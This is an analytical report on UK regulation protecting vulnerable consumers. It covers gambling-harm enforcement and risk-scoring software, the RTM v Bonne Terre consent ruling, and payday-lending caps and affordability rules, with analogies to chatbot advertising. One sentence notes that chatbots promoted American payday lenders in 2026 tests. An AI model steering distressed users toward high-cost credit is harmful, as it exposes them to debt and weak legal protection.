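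Betfred sometimes took several days to review customers who had already given cause for concern, which was too slow to prevent large losses within a day. SBC News' *Betfred asserts plan in action after 900k Gambling Commission settlement* (2026) reports that one customer lost £17,900 within 24 hours without any further contact from the company.

The payment was about 50 times what that customer lost in a day. Whether it deters other companies depends on how often the Commission catches them. SBC News describes the Commission as rather quiet on enforcement in 2026 compared with the previous four years.

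The Commission fined Platinum Gaming, which runs Unibet's British site, £10 million. STV News' *Unibet operator fined £10 million for social responsibility failures* reports that one customer lost £5,000 within 24 hours of registering and more than £16,000 in under three months. The company also failed to contact someone who lost more than £31,000 within nine months. The fine also covered weak anti-money-laundering controls, so it is unclear how much of it was for neglecting vulnerable customers.

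Platinum Gaming had already paid £2.9 million for similar failings in 2023. According to The Independent, John Pierce, the Commission's director of enforcement, said the whole industry had made progress in reducing unchecked high spending, but this company had again failed to act on "clear markers of harm".

Paddy Power Betfair is another repeat offender. In 2023 the Gambling Commission fined it £490,000 for marketing to vulnerable consumers. The company later agreed to pay £2 million after the Commission investigated again and found that it had noticed one customer's 300 bets, worth £20,000, only when the losses set off an alert.

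These companies had the information they needed in their records of every deposit and bet, but they either set their alerts too high or responded too slowly. The cases can't show how common such failures are, because the Commission publishes the failures it finds and has no equivalent list of customers whom companies helped in time.

### Do the algorithms find people in trouble?

Large gambling companies can't watch millions of accounts by hand, so they use software to score customers' risk. Marionneau and colleagues reviewed 31 academic studies of such models and 11 commercial or in-house products.

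Most of the academic models identified harm that had already happened. Only 13 of the studies tried to forecast anything, usually no further ahead than the next day. The models seem reasonably good at finding the roughly 1% of customers with the most severe problems, but much worse at finding people whose problems are milder or just beginning. Marionneau and colleagues also cite a test of markers of harm on two groups of sports bettors. Fewer than 1% of the bettors ever crossed any risk threshold, although far more than 1% of online gamblers have problems.

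Lower thresholds would catch more people but also produce more false alarms. The review gives the example of 1,000 customers, 10 of whom have a gambling problem. A model that looks excellent by the usual measure might find nine of them and wrongly flag 100 others, so only 8% of the people it flagged would have a problem. That error rate is tolerable if the company only shows flagged customers a pop-up about spending, but not if it closes their accounts. The Commission's graduated response therefore makes sense, as long as companies move on from pop-ups when the signs get worse.

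The commercial products are harder to judge because their makers publish little beyond promotional descriptions. Only one of the websites in the review gave details of how its models worked, by providing sample code. One product, Xuvi, lets each gambling company adjust what counts as problematic. Another, Bet Buddy, can use the same algorithm to sort customers for protective messages, promotions and efforts to stop them leaving.

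This last design creates a conflict of interest. The software could send a gambler who is chasing losses either a warning or a bonus, and the company chooses which. Character.AI's risk scores raised the same worry when the company went up for sale, but a gambling company could repurpose its scores without a change of ownership.

Academic research isn't fully independent of the industry either. Five of the 31 studies had direct industry funding, and another 12 declared no funding but reported connections to gambling companies. Researchers often have little choice but to work with those companies, because they own the data.

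### Do the interventions work?

Finding people in trouble is useful only if the company then helps them. Marionneau and colleagues found little research on whether duties like Britain's reduce harm. Interviews in Sweden, which has a similar duty, suggest that companies let some obviously excessive gamblers continue.

Most of the evidence on Britain's financial vulnerability check comes from the gambling companies themselves. Webster and Sutcliffe collected data from companies that together serve about 90% of British online gamblers. In the first three months, at the £500 threshold, the companies checked an average of 7% of their active accounts. They received 78% of the results within ten minutes. Most companies said the checks gave them useful information and prompted earlier conversations with customers at risk.

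That is encouraging, but it covers only how the checks run and doesn't show what happened to the customers. Some companies wrongly believed that the results included credit data. The Commission also plans to study the effects of the lower threshold.

The gradual introduction of risk assessments gives the Commission a chance to get better evidence. It could compare customers who deposit slightly more than £5,000 in a day with those who deposit slightly less, and see whose debts grow over the following year. Researchers would need bank data, with the customers' consent, because gambling records alone wouldn't distinguish a customer who had moved to another site from one who had stopped.

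### Privacy and intrusion

Many gamblers object to a betting company looking into their finances when a car dealer or a clothes shop would not. The Gambling Commission replies that Parliament regulates gambling partly because it can cause harm, and that most customers will never have a risk assessment. For those who do, the assessment won't affect their credit score. According to its *Summary of checks overall*, companies will never see customers' bank accounts.

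The more serious privacy problem is that a company might use the results to exploit customers. Knowing that someone has just defaulted on a loan would help the company protect them, but it would also help the company target them with a well-timed bonus. The Commission says it will ban any commercial use of the assessments. It may struggle to enforce the ban at companies that use the same software for protection and promotion, because an outsider can't easily tell why a customer received a particular offer.

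A check can also lead to unfair treatment. A court judgment may concern a small or disputed bill, and Webster and Sutcliffe warn companies against automatically blocking an account because of a single judgment. But some respondents to the Gambling Commission's consultation, particularly academics and people with experience of gambling harm, wanted companies to go further and check every customer's public records at registration.

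Gambling companies also complain that credit agencies sometimes hold conflicting data about the same person. *Data inconsistences and ‘self-harm on an immense scale’, industry reacts* (Evans, 2026) reported their objections the day after the July decision. Rhodes concedes that the agencies' data differ, but says the most likely error is understating a customer's difficulties. If she is right, the inconsistency will probably cause more missed cases than false accusations. She also accepts that companies need to know how recent and how severe a customer's difficulties are, and says the Commission will help the agencies improve this information.

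### Moving to unlicensed sites

The industry's strongest objection is that strict checks will push people towards unlicensed sites, where they have no protection. The risk assessments haven't begun, so reports in some newspapers that they are already doing this are wrong. Companies already ask some customers for bank statements or payslips, partly to prevent money laundering, and those requests may well drive people away. Rhodes argues that automatic assessments will reduce the problem because companies will need fewer documents.

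This is a good answer for heavy gamblers with healthy finances, who won't notice the assessment. It is less convincing for someone whose assessment reveals serious debts, because they have a strong reason to go elsewhere if the company then limits their deposits. The Commission hopes companies will respond with measures mild enough to keep such customers in the licensed market, but milder measures protect them less.

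The dispute is also about lost revenue. The Commission says it expects the assessments to reduce the industry's income, mainly because high spenders in financial difficulty will spend less. A company that warns about unlicensed sites may be right, but it also stands to lose revenue from some of its highest-spending customers.

### The stricter Dutch rule

Unlike Britain, the Netherlands checks whether customers can afford to gamble as much as they do. Forrest and McHale, writing just before the rule took effect in 2024, describe a compulsory check on anyone who deposits more than €700 in a month. The company may not accept deposits above 30% of the customer's income. The gambling data company Blask still gives €700 as the threshold.

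Someone with an income of €3,000 a month can therefore deposit up to €900. The rule would stop a Dutch customer in Daniel's position from gambling away half his income, even if he had never missed a payment, and it would limit the widow with savings but a small pension. It protects people on low incomes less, because the company doesn't have to check anyone depositing less than €700. A customer with an income of €1,500 a month could deposit nearly half of it without a check.

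Dutch companies also have to watch for specific signals, whereas British companies have more freedom to define their own. Marionneau and colleagues list some of the Dutch signals, including gambling for more than six hours in a day and a bank transfer that fails for lack of funds. A fixed signal may be wrong for some customers, but a company can't quietly loosen it to protect its revenue.

Other countries cap deposits. Germany limits deposits for online sports betting to €1,000 a month across all licensed companies, so a customer can't get round the limit by opening an account with another of them. Belgium's limit is €200 a week on each website, and customers can apply for an exemption.

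Forrest and McHale warn that firm limits could send heavy gamblers to unlicensed sites, and British companies say the same about Britain's checks. The risk may be greater under the Dutch rule, because it also stops people who are not in debt and see no reason to cut down. But the Dutch rule can protect people while they still have money to lose, whereas the British risk assessment can flag Daniel only after he has fallen behind on his debts.

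## RTM v Bonne Terre: a problem gambler's consent to targeted marketing

English courts have refused to impose a general duty of care on gambling companies, so a man known in court as RTM sued Sky Betting and Gaming under data protection law instead. He argued that his consent to its marketing was invalid because he was addicted to gambling. The High Court found in his favour in January 2025, but the Court of Appeal overturned that decision on 21 April 2026. The case matters beyond gambling because companies in many other industries rely on the same kind of consent.

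### The marketing RTM received

RTM's claim covers his gambling from 2017 to late 2018 or early 2019, because he was too late to sue over anything earlier, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). He described his gambling as "compulsive, out of control and destructive".

According to the official summary of the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the company placed cookies, small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor, on RTM's devices or browser, processed his personal data and sent him targeted marketing. RTM said this led him to gamble more and lose more than he otherwise would have. Information Rights and Wrongs' *“Consent” must be assessed objectively, says Court of Appeal* (2026) quotes his claim that the company built the marketing from "extensive information" about his use of its platforms and that the marketing "fed his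 compulsive behaviour".

Direct Message News' *Judge rules sky bets marketing unlawful* (2026) reports 1,389 marketing emails, or nearly two a day if they cover the whole claim period. The figure needs some caution because the article presents the High Court's ruling as current four months after the appeal judges overturned it.

It is also unclear how much the cookies contributed to the emails. The High Court found that the company had used the cookies to personalise its marketing to RTM, but the appeal judges held that the evidence didn't support this finding.

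### The High Court looks at his state of mind

British data protection law defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of someone's wishes, made by a statement or a clear action such as ticking a box. A company that relies on consent has to prove that it got it. The rules on cookies and marketing emails use the same definition.

The trial judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, accepted that RTM had deliberately taken actions that indicated consent, had the mental capacity to agree, and wanted the marketing, "even perhaps craved it". But she held that valid consent also required a person to agree in their own mind or, failing that, to make a fully autonomous choice, and that the company needed evidence of this that met a minimum standard. RTM's consent met none of these requirements. She found that his gambling had compromised his autonomy so much that he hadn't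 agreed freely enough, which made everything the company did with his data in those years unlawful.

This view has considerable merit, because a consent box is supposed to let people refuse, and it helps least when someone will click on anything to reach a bet. Collins Rice wrote that for people like RTM the consent process meant "nothing other than barriers to gambling to be overcome".

Her ruling was much harder on the company. The company had controls, in line with the gambling regulator's requirements, to avoid marketing to problem gamblers. She accepted that these reduced the risk but called the remaining risk "ultimately ineradicable", because some of the relevant information about a gambler is private. Under her test, the company could still have broken the law in its dealings with any problem gambler its software failed to identify, however careful it had been.

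### The Court of Appeal looks at what he did

Lord Justice Warby, with whom the other two judges agreed, replaced this with a two-stage objective test. The company must first show that the customer made a statement or took a clear action that signified agreement. It must then show that this indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Courts judge both stages from what passed between the company and the customer, and from the general character of their relationship. The company doesn't have to prove what was in the customer's mind.

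Under the objective test, two people who read the same clear notice and tick the same box have both consented, even if one did so on a quiet afternoon and the other at three in the morning after gambling away the rent.

The Court of Appeal found support for this reading in the wording of the legislation, earlier cases, official guidance and the need for legal certainty. Warby, quoted by the law firm Mills & Reeve, thought it unlikely that lawmakers had wanted a consent regime that was "impossible for data controllers" to comply with. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Sky Betting case update* adds that the High Court's approach would have challenged the much broader principle that people with mental capacity are bound by their unwise and even irrational decisions.

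According to Slaughter and May, a court can still consider what kinds of people a company deals with and the particular risks of its business, and these might call for simpler and clearer language. A companion app with many lonely users might therefore have to explain its use of their data more plainly than a shop would, but it wouldn't have to ask whether loneliness had impaired a particular user's ability to consent.

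The judges went further than the gambling company had asked. In the full Court of Appeal judgment, *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, Warby explains that both Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, accepted that a gambling problem might affect consent if the company knew or ought to have known about it. Companies would then have been responsible only for what they could find out, which would have met the objection that they can't read minds. According to Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026), the court rejected this approach because the judges thought it impractical and likely to reintroduce the problems of a subjective test indirectly.

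### Unfair use of data that someone agreed to share

Even with valid consent, a company must process personal data fairly. Warby suggested that processing might not be fair if the company "knew or should have known" that something had overridden the customer's will or impaired their ability to choose. He added that a Gambling Commission code on protecting vulnerable people might be relevant in a future case.

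He also left a small opening within consent itself. If a customer "makes it known" to the company that they have an affliction that casts real doubt on their ability to choose freely, their agreement might not be "unambiguous". Neither remark binds later courts, because the judges didn't need either to decide the appeal. Together they suggest that the company's knowledge could matter in different ways:

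| What the company has | Is the consent valid? | Could using the data be unfair? |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of a problem | Yes | Probably not on this ground |
| Records that point to a problem, such as repeated all-night gambling | Yes | Perhaps, if it should have known |
| The customer's own statement that they can't choose freely | Perhaps not | Perhaps |

RTM can still make the fairness argument. The Court of Appeal sent his case back to the High Court, which had decided it on consent alone and had not ruled on his claims about unfair processing and other data protection principles. He would also have to show that the marketing caused him loss or distress, since the High Court had postponed the question of compensation.

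The objective test may not be final. On 28 September 2026 the UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal on part of his case. The court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists three issues he raised, including whether consent is purely objective, but doesn't show which of them the court agreed to hear.

Some data protection rules protect vulnerable people without requiring an assessment of their state of mind. In September 2024 the Information Commissioner reprimanded Bonne Terre, one of the two companies behind Sky Betting, for unlawfully placing cookies on users' devices, a breach that did not depend on whether those users were vulnerable. This also limits the remedy, because a company can correct its cookie notice and keep marketing to people who can't resist it.

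### A gambler who had asked to be stopped

RTM's difficulty was that the company said it didn't know. Graham Calvert had told his bookmaker, and he lost too.

Calvert began betting by telephone with William Hill in May 2006. In June he told the company that he had serious gambling problems and asked it to exclude him from telephone betting for six months, according to the New Law Journal's *Law reports* (2009). William Hill agreed but kept taking his bets because of a failure in its internal systems. He lost about £2 million in the second half of the year.

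The High Court held in March 2008 that William Hill had taken on a limited duty of care by agreeing to exclude Calvert, and had breached it. CMS's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* explains that the company didn't have to pay damages because Calvert was a pathological gambler who would have ruined himself anyway. The Court of Appeal upheld the result that December. William Hill's duty was only to stop him from betting with it by telephone, and he would probably have placed ruinous bets with other bookmakers.

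Under this reasoning, the more compulsive a gambler is, the weaker his claim, because he would more likely have lost the money somewhere else. The people who most need an exclusion to work are therefore the least able to recover their losses when it fails. The argument may be less convincing today when a gambler has signed up to GamStop, although he could still turn to unlicensed sites.

Judges have since used similar reasoning about online gambling. In Gibson v Betfair, which the Court of Appeal decided in December 2025, experts agreed that the customer had a gambling disorder, but he had hidden it from Betfair and given the company financial information suggesting he could afford his losses. Clifford Chance (2025) notes that the trial judge also thought the customer would probably have gambled elsewhere if Betfair had intervened.

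### What puts a company on notice

In November 2026 the High Court ruled on a claim by the family of Luke Ashton, who died in April 2021, against the company behind Betfair over its failure to intervene in his gambling. Mr Justice Swift held that a gambling company has a duty only to prevent psychiatric injury that it can foresee. That would probably require it to be on notice of a diagnosed gambling disorder, or of behaviour so extreme that it showed a total lack of control. He dismissed the claim because the evidence didn't establish that Ashton had the disorder and because Betfair couldn't have foreseen the injury.

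Swift also refused to give customers a right to sue over the duties in gambling companies' licences. Andrews (2026) reports in *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators' duty of care* that Swift considered those duties too imprecise for civil claims and stressed the importance of personal autonomy. Andrews writes for the barristers' chambers that represented Betfair's side, but Bethan Lloyd of Wiggin Law, another firm, reads the case in much the same way. She told Evans (2026), for *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*, that its main importance is to narrow the circumstances in which a company can be held to have known about a disorder.

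Together with the ruling on consent, this means that a distressed customer's click counts as valid consent and that the customer can rarely sue for negligence. Protection therefore has to come mainly from duties that bind the company regardless of what the customer agreed to, and that someone else can enforce.

### When users describe their own state of mind

The courts' main practical reason for judging consent objectively is that a company can't know its customers' state of mind. This is largely true of a bookmaker, which sees deposits and bets and has to guess at the rest. It is less true of a chatbot company, because someone may tell ChatGPT that they have bipolar disorder, haven't slept for three nights and can't stop buying things. OpenAI already uses software to keep ads away from such conversations and to estimate how many users are in distress.

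Vulnerability will remain hard to detect in some users. Gibson hid his disorder from Betfair, and others would hide theirs from a chatbot. Someone with a delusion may not realise there is anything to disclose, and a user who describes a breakdown may be writing a novel or asking about a sister. The law is also unsettled on whether a user has made something known to a company if only its software has processed the message. A company that used the same message to choose an ad would find it awkward to argue that it did not know what the user had disclosed.

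The timing of the disclosure also matters. Suppose the sleepless user agreed to personalised ads in March and wrote about the spending in June. The March agreement was unambiguous, so Warby's remark about unambiguous consent might help the user only if the company asked for consent again in June. The fairness argument suits this case better because it depends on what the company knows when it uses the data.

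Legal certainty is also a weaker objection to a fairness duty than to a subjective test of consent. If a user's consent turned out to be invalid, everything the company had done based on it would have been unlawful from the start. A duty to stop personalised ads once a user has disclosed a crisis would apply only from the message containing the disclosure. Stopping the ads by mistake would cost the company very little, because each user brings in so little advertising revenue.

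If a company's duty depended only on what it actually knew, it would have a reason not to look for signs of distress in its users. OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for such signs in early 2025, and this would have counted in its favour under that rule. Warby's phrase "should have known" avoids much of this problem, as long as courts expect a company to notice what its users tell it plainly.

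Even a user who had told the chatbot everything could lose a claim for the reason Calvert did, that the harm would have happened anyway. Someone who took out a ruinous loan after clicking on an ad might well have found the same loan elsewhere. It would be harder to argue that a person who had become dependent on one AI companion would have grown just as attached to another. Regulators can avoid the question, as the Gambling Commission did when it obtained its settlement from Betfred without having to prove that customers wouldn't have lost the same money at another bookmaker.

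## High-cost credit in Britain: affordability, price caps and the Consumer Duty

British payday lenders advertised small loans that customers would repay on their next payday, but about half their revenue came from loans that lasted longer. The FCA has regulated these lenders since April 2014. It requires them to check whether a customer can afford a loan, caps what the loan can cost, and expects all financial firms to monitor how their customers fare. It can enforce these rules itself, so a distressed customer doesn't have to win in court to be protected.

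### How late repayment became profitable

The Office of Fair Trading's *Payday Loans* (2013) describes the market shortly before the FCA began regulating it. The average loan was for about £270 over 30 days and cost £25 per £100 borrowed. Customers who couldn't repay could often roll the loan over, paying more charges to keep the money for longer. Customers rolled over or refinanced 28% of loans, and those loans brought in almost half of lenders' revenue. The 5% of loans that customers extended at least four times brought in 19%.

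At the average price, a customer who borrowed £200 and repaid on time would pay £50 in charges. One who rolled the loan over four times would pay £50 a month for five months, or £250, and still owe the £200.

Some lenders deliberately encouraged rollovers. The Office of Fair Trading inspected 50 lenders and found that 17 promoted rollovers as a feature of the loan. Staff at two large high-street firms told inspectors that rollovers were key "profit drivers". Only six of the 50 lenders could produce documents showing that they had assessed customers' disposable income. Of the 44 that allowed rollovers, 14 said they checked affordability every time.

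Competition didn't correct this, because borrowers paid little attention to the cost of repaying late. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Payday lending market investigation* (2015) attributes their inattention partly to overconfidence and partly to poor information about late fees. Customers repaid 22% of the loans from 2012 late, and had not fully repaid another 14% by October 2013. These customers resemble the borrowers in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, who choose a loan for its headline terms and then pay extra for repaying late. In that model competition leaves lenders with no profit, but Britain's three largest payday lenders earned returns well above their cost of capital for most of 2009 to 2013.

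About 40% of online borrowers came through lead generators, websites that collect loan applications and sell them to lenders. These sites often sold an application to the highest bidder, whatever that lender charged borrowers. Lenders with cheaper loans couldn't afford to bid as much, so the auction gave lenders a reason to raise prices. A chatbot company that auctions ads beside questions about debt could create the same incentive.

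Lenders also relied on repeat customers. The average customer took out six loans a year, and more than 80% of new loans went to people who had already borrowed from the same lender. *Profitability of payday lending companies* (2014) found that interest still made up about 83% of the major lenders' revenue in 2012, although fees for rollovers, late payment and fast transfers had been growing. Limiting late fees alone would therefore have left most of the profit from long debts in place.

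### Risk to the lender and risk to the borrower

A lender already has a commercial reason to check whether it will get its money back. The FCA's *Assessing creditworthiness in consumer credit* (2017) calls this credit risk and distinguishes it from affordability, which is how difficult repayment will be for the customer. The two often coincide, but a lender can profit from a loan that the borrower cannot afford.

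Daniel, the gambler in the earlier example, takes home £2,000 a month. Suppose his rent, bills, food and minimum card payments come to £1,900, and he borrows £200 until payday. He will owe up to £248 but have only £100 to spare. If he has given the lender a continuous payment authority, which lets it take money from his account, the lender can collect the full £248 on the day his salary arrives. The lender runs little risk, but Daniel is £148 short and has to miss a bill or borrow again.

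Under the FCA's *CONC 5.2A Creditworthiness assessment*, in force since November 2018, a lender must consider both risks before it lends. It has to ask whether the customer can make the repayments:

- on time, from income or from savings the customer intends to use;
- without borrowing more;
- without missing other payments that the customer is obliged to make;
- without significant damage to the customer's finances.

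Unless the answer is obvious, the lender must estimate the customer's income, and it generally can't rely on the customer's word alone. It must also estimate essential spending. It can use statistics for this unless it has reason to think they don't fit the customer, for example because of an unusually large family. The lender must allow for any foreseeable fall in income. It should also consider anything it already knows that suggests the customer is vulnerable, such as a mental health problem. Daniel's loan would fail this assessment, whereas the gambling checks would not cover his income at all.

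The FCA lets lenders adjust the depth of the assessment to the cost and size of the loan. It sets no maximum ratio of debt to income, although its research found a much higher risk of financial distress among applicants whose debts approached or exceeded a year's net income. This flexibility keeps small loans cheap to process, but it also lets lenders choose the check that refuses the fewest profitable customers.

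Citizens Advice's *Payday loans after the cap* found that many lenders were still failing to check affordability properly. Borrowers who'd had no check were nearly twice as likely to have trouble repaying as those who remembered being asked about their ability to repay. The comparison depends on people's memories, and careless lenders may attract customers who were already in more financial trouble, so better checks might not have halved repayment problems. The FCA's 2018 rules, which came later, were meant to clarify lenders' obligations.

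### What a £200 loan can cost

Parliament ordered the FCA to cap the price of these loans, and the cap took effect on 2 January 2015. It covers most unsecured loans that last up to a year and have an annual percentage rate of at least 100%, but not overdrafts or loans that an agent collects at the customer's home. The FCA set three limits:

- Interest and fees can't exceed 0.8% of the outstanding loan per day.
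- Fees for default can't exceed £15, and interest after default can't exceed the original maximum rate.
- Total interest and fees can't exceed the amount borrowed.

On a £200 loan over 30 days, a lender can charge at most £200 × 0.008 × 30 = £48. If the borrower then defaults, the lender can add a £15 fee and charge £1.72 a day in interest on the combined £215. Total charges reach £200 about 110 days after the loan began, and the lender can add nothing more after that.

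The table compares this with what the lender could charge if it lent the same £200 every month to people who repaid on time.

| Days since the first loan | Charges owed by one borrower who pays nothing | Charges from a series of borrowers who repay on time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | £48 | £48 |
| 60 | £115 | £96 |
| 90 | £166 | £144 |
| 120 | £200 | £192 |
| 180 | £200 | £288 |
| 360 | £200 | £576 |

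The borrower in default owes slightly more at first, but the lender has to chase the money and may never get it. After about four months, the lender would have earned more from borrowers who repaid on time, even if the late borrower eventually paid everything. Lenders can therefore still earn something from late payment, but the cap removes the profit from letting a debt run on.

The FCA's *Proposals for a price cap on high-cost short-term credit* (2014) explains how the regulator chose the cap levels. The FCA modelled eight lenders and 16 million loans, and tested daily caps from 0.4% to 1%. Lower caps would have driven out more lenders. It also considered total caps from 50% to 200% of the loan, and found that 50% would restrict longer loans too much while 200% would do too little for people who struggled to repay. It set the default fee cap at £15 to give borrowers a reason to pay on time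 without rewarding lenders for poor affordability checks.

The cap's effect depended on the lender. MoneySavingExpert (2014) reported that Wonga, one of the three largest lenders, charged £37.15 for a £100 loan over 30 days, and more than £100 in total if the borrower fell far behind. Under the cap, the same loan costs at most £24 if repaid on time and about £94 if repaid 60 days late. Most of that saving comes from the lower daily rate and default fee, because Wonga already stopped adding interest after 60 days. The limit on total cost matters more for customers of lenders that would have let debts grow for longer.

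The cap applies to each loan separately, so someone who borrows £200 afresh every month for a year can pay £576 in charges without any lender breaking it. FCA rules have also limited rollovers to two per loan since 2014, but a customer can take out a new loan to repay the old one, with much the same effect. Only the affordability assessment can prevent this, since a customer who has to borrow again to repay a loan can't afford it.

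### A smaller and cheaper market

The FCA's *High-cost credit* (2017) reviewed the market two years after the cap began.

| | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers a year | 1.7 million (2013) | 760,000 (2016) |
| Loans a year | 10.3 million (2013) | 3.6 million (2016) |
| Amount lent | £2.5 billion (2013) | just over £1 billion (2016) |
| Typical cost of a loan | over £100 | about £60 |
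| Share of revenue from late payment and default | about half | 20–25% |

The last row comes from research cited by respondents to the review and is the best sign that lenders' incentives changed. Default rates on new loans also fell considerably. More borrowers missed a single payment, mainly because lenders had switched to loans with several instalments, but most of these borrowers caught up. The share of the debt charity StepChange's clients with payday debts fell from 23.4% in 2013 to 16.3% in 2016.

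The cap can't account for all of this, because much of the fall in the number of loans came before it. The number in the first half of 2015 was 54% lower than a year earlier but only 28% lower than in the preceding six months. The FCA had already limited rollovers and lenders' attempts to take money from customers' accounts, and it did not try to separate the effects of those limits from the effect of the cap.

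At the end of 2014, first-time borrowers were about 6% to 8% more likely to have a problem on their credit record, such as a missed payment, than expected from their history. The cap made no difference to this extra risk in the months after it began. The FCA concluded that the price of the loan was probably not the main cause. Some people may be worse off with another debt, even a cheaper one, and for them the affordability assessment matters more than the cap.

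Lending later recovered somewhat. The FCA's *Consumer credit — high-cost short-term credit lending data* shows more than 5.4 million loans in the year to June 2018. By then borrowers were due to repay an average of 1.65 times what they had borrowed, according to Credit Connect's *FCA publishes high-cost short-term credit report* (2019). That is £65 on top of every £100 borrowed, much more than the £24 on a 30-day loan, because interest builds up for longer on instalment loans.

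### Wonga and the cost of old loans

Many lenders left the market. By 2017, 188 firms had withdrawn their applications for FCA authorisation, often because they were unlikely to meet its standards. Another 144 had permission to make these loans, but only about 30 were lending in December 2016. Based on its modelling, the FCA had expected even fewer to survive, perhaps only a handful.

Lenders also had to compensate customers for loans they should never have made. Complaints about payday loans to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' disputes with financial firms without charging the customer, rose by 227% in 2016. The service upheld 59% of them, compared with 43% of complaints about all products. Most of the payday loan complaints concerned loans made some time earlier, so the increase reflects lenders' past conduct more than the effect of the cap.

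These claims helped push Wonga into administration in August 2018. Customers owed compensation eventually received about 4p for each pound. Compensation can make unaffordable lending unprofitable in the long run, but it is a weak deterrent to a company that may not last that long, and a poor remedy for its customers. Assessing affordability before lending avoids both problems.

### What refused borrowers did next

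Lenders and their trade bodies warn that strict rules shut out people who need credit. *Horizon Scan 2026* (2026), by the CCTA, a trade body for consumer lenders, describes access to regulated credit as essential to financial inclusion and under significant pressure. The concern is reasonable. In the FCA's 2017 survey, 76% of payday borrowers had no accessible savings when they applied, and the most common reason for borrowing was to pay living expenses. Any affordability assessment will refuse some people who would have managed the repayments.

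Before the cap took effect, the FCA estimated that about 70,000 people, or 7% of borrowers, would lose access to payday loans because of it. The number of borrowers fell by far more, mostly because fewer people applied. Only 4% of former borrowers said they had stopped because a lender had turned them down, while 61% said their finances had improved. Lenders had also cut back on marketing. Among former borrowers, 27% had chosen their lender mainly because of its advertising, compared with 16% of current borrowers. Advertising may therefore have driven some of the earlier demand more than need did.

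In the same survey, 60% of people who had been refused didn't then borrow from anyone else. About a quarter turned to friends, family or other informal sources, and 15% took out another formal credit product. Only 1% said they had missed a bill as a result of the refusal. The FCA found no clear sign that more people were using illegal lenders, although those who do are hard to reach and reluctant to talk about it.

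Among people refused a loan, 63% said it had been for the best. This widely quoted figure is less persuasive than it looks, because 61% of people who got a loan were also happy with their decision. People may come to accept whatever happened to them.

The FCA's research before setting the cap is better evidence. Using the credit records of 4.6 million people, the FCA found that people who narrowly qualified for a loan were worse off in the medium term than people who were narrowly refused. The two groups should be similar in other ways, so the loan probably caused the difference. The finding applies to people near the lender's cut-off, where a price cap or a stricter check changes the decision. Some of them may still have badly needed the money. The FCA also found that borrowers with the lowest credit scores were generally better off in the short term, but much more likely to become worse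 off within three to twelve months. Someone who needs to repair a car to get to work might reasonably accept that trade-off.

### The American rule that never took effect

Unlike Britain, the United States abandoned a federal requirement for affordability checks on payday loans. In 2017 its Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would have required payday lenders to check whether borrowers could repay and still meet their basic living expenses. In July 2020, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew this requirement before any lender had to comply, arguing that the evidence was too weak to justify reducing access to credit. It kept a separate limit on lenders' attempts to withdraw money from borrowers' accounts.

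Congress had also barred the bureau from capping interest rates, so the price of a payday loan in America depends mainly on state law. Some states effectively ban these loans, while others allow prices that would be illegal in Britain. The payday lenders that chatbots promoted in the 2026 tests were American, so a borrower who followed the suggestion would have had much less protection in some states than in others.

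### Judging firms by what happens to customers

Affordability rules and price caps deal with known problems in one kind of product. The FCA's broader approach began with its 2021 guidance on vulnerable customers, which groups the causes of vulnerability into four drivers: health, life events, resilience and capability. The FCA expects firms to understand these drivers among their customers, train staff to respond, and check whether vulnerable customers do as well as others.

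The Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, made the general obligation stricter. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm. This might close part of the gap that the price cap leaves. If a lender's records showed that customers usually fell behind after their sixth loan, the lender would find it hard to call the harm unforeseeable, even if each loan had stayed within the cap.

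The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) says that firms must review the outcomes their customers get, identify groups that do worse, find out why, and change the product or process responsible. They must also include "appropriate friction", meaning steps that give customers time to understand and consider their options, whereas payday lenders had competed on speed.

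To meet these requirements, a firm has to know, for instance, whether recently bereaved customers fall into arrears more often than others, and whether its help makes any difference. Showing that its staff followed a script isn't enough. This approach can catch harms that nobody thought to ban, but it is harder to enforce than a £15 limit, because the firm has a large say in what counts as a good outcome and collects the evidence itself.

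### The 2025 review

An FCA review suggests that many firms haven't managed this. The FCA asked 29 firms in 12 markets how they monitored outcomes for vulnerable customers, and most couldn't show that they did so effectively. Some hadn't defined a good outcome. Others measured what was easy to count, such as whether staff had followed the firm's procedures on calls.

Firms rated themselves more highly in a separate voluntary survey. Of the 725 that replied, 88% said they were taking full or strong action to train staff on vulnerability. But only 49% used feedback from vulnerable customers, and 29% tracked how many customers were referred to extra support or took it up. The two groups of firms were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a regulator should ask for evidence instead of relying on firms' descriptions.

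Waiting for customers to explain their difficulties doesn't work well either. CMS's *FCA: Firms' treatment of vulnerable customers review* (2025) reports that only four in ten vulnerable customers said they had told their provider about their needs. Of those who had, 58% said the firm acted to provide the support they needed. These figures imply that fewer than a quarter of vulnerable customers both told their provider and got that support. Some banks and building societies have begun using AI to look for signs of vulnerability, which the FCA lists as good practice.

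According to the FCA's *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances*, vulnerable customers still report worse outcomes than other people. Illness or a low income can lead to worse outcomes even when a firm behaves well, so this doesn't prove the Duty has failed. The FCA left its guidance unchanged and published examples of good and bad practice instead.

CCTA's *Regulatory News* (2026) reports that the FCA began consulting in mid-2026 on changes to the Duty, including when firms that sell a product together can rely on one another. This matters for vulnerable customers because the 2025 review found that firms often lacked data from brokers and other companies that sold their products.

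The FCA's own monitoring also has gaps. The Credit Research Centre (2026) explains that the FCA promised in 2017 to review the price cap again after three years, but postponed this because of Covid and the rising cost of living. The new review began in 2026, and in September the FCA dropped its second stage, which would have analysed market data. According to the FCA's *High-cost short-term credit*, it did so because lenders and consumer groups broadly supported keeping the cap and made no strong call to change its level.

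Two months earlier, in *Information on high-cost short-term credit (HCSTC) loans* (2026), the FCA had told a member of the public that it held no figures for arrears or defaults on these loans in 2024 and 2025. It now plans to monitor the market with new data on individual loans. Until it publishes default rates again, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement it found in 2017 has lasted.

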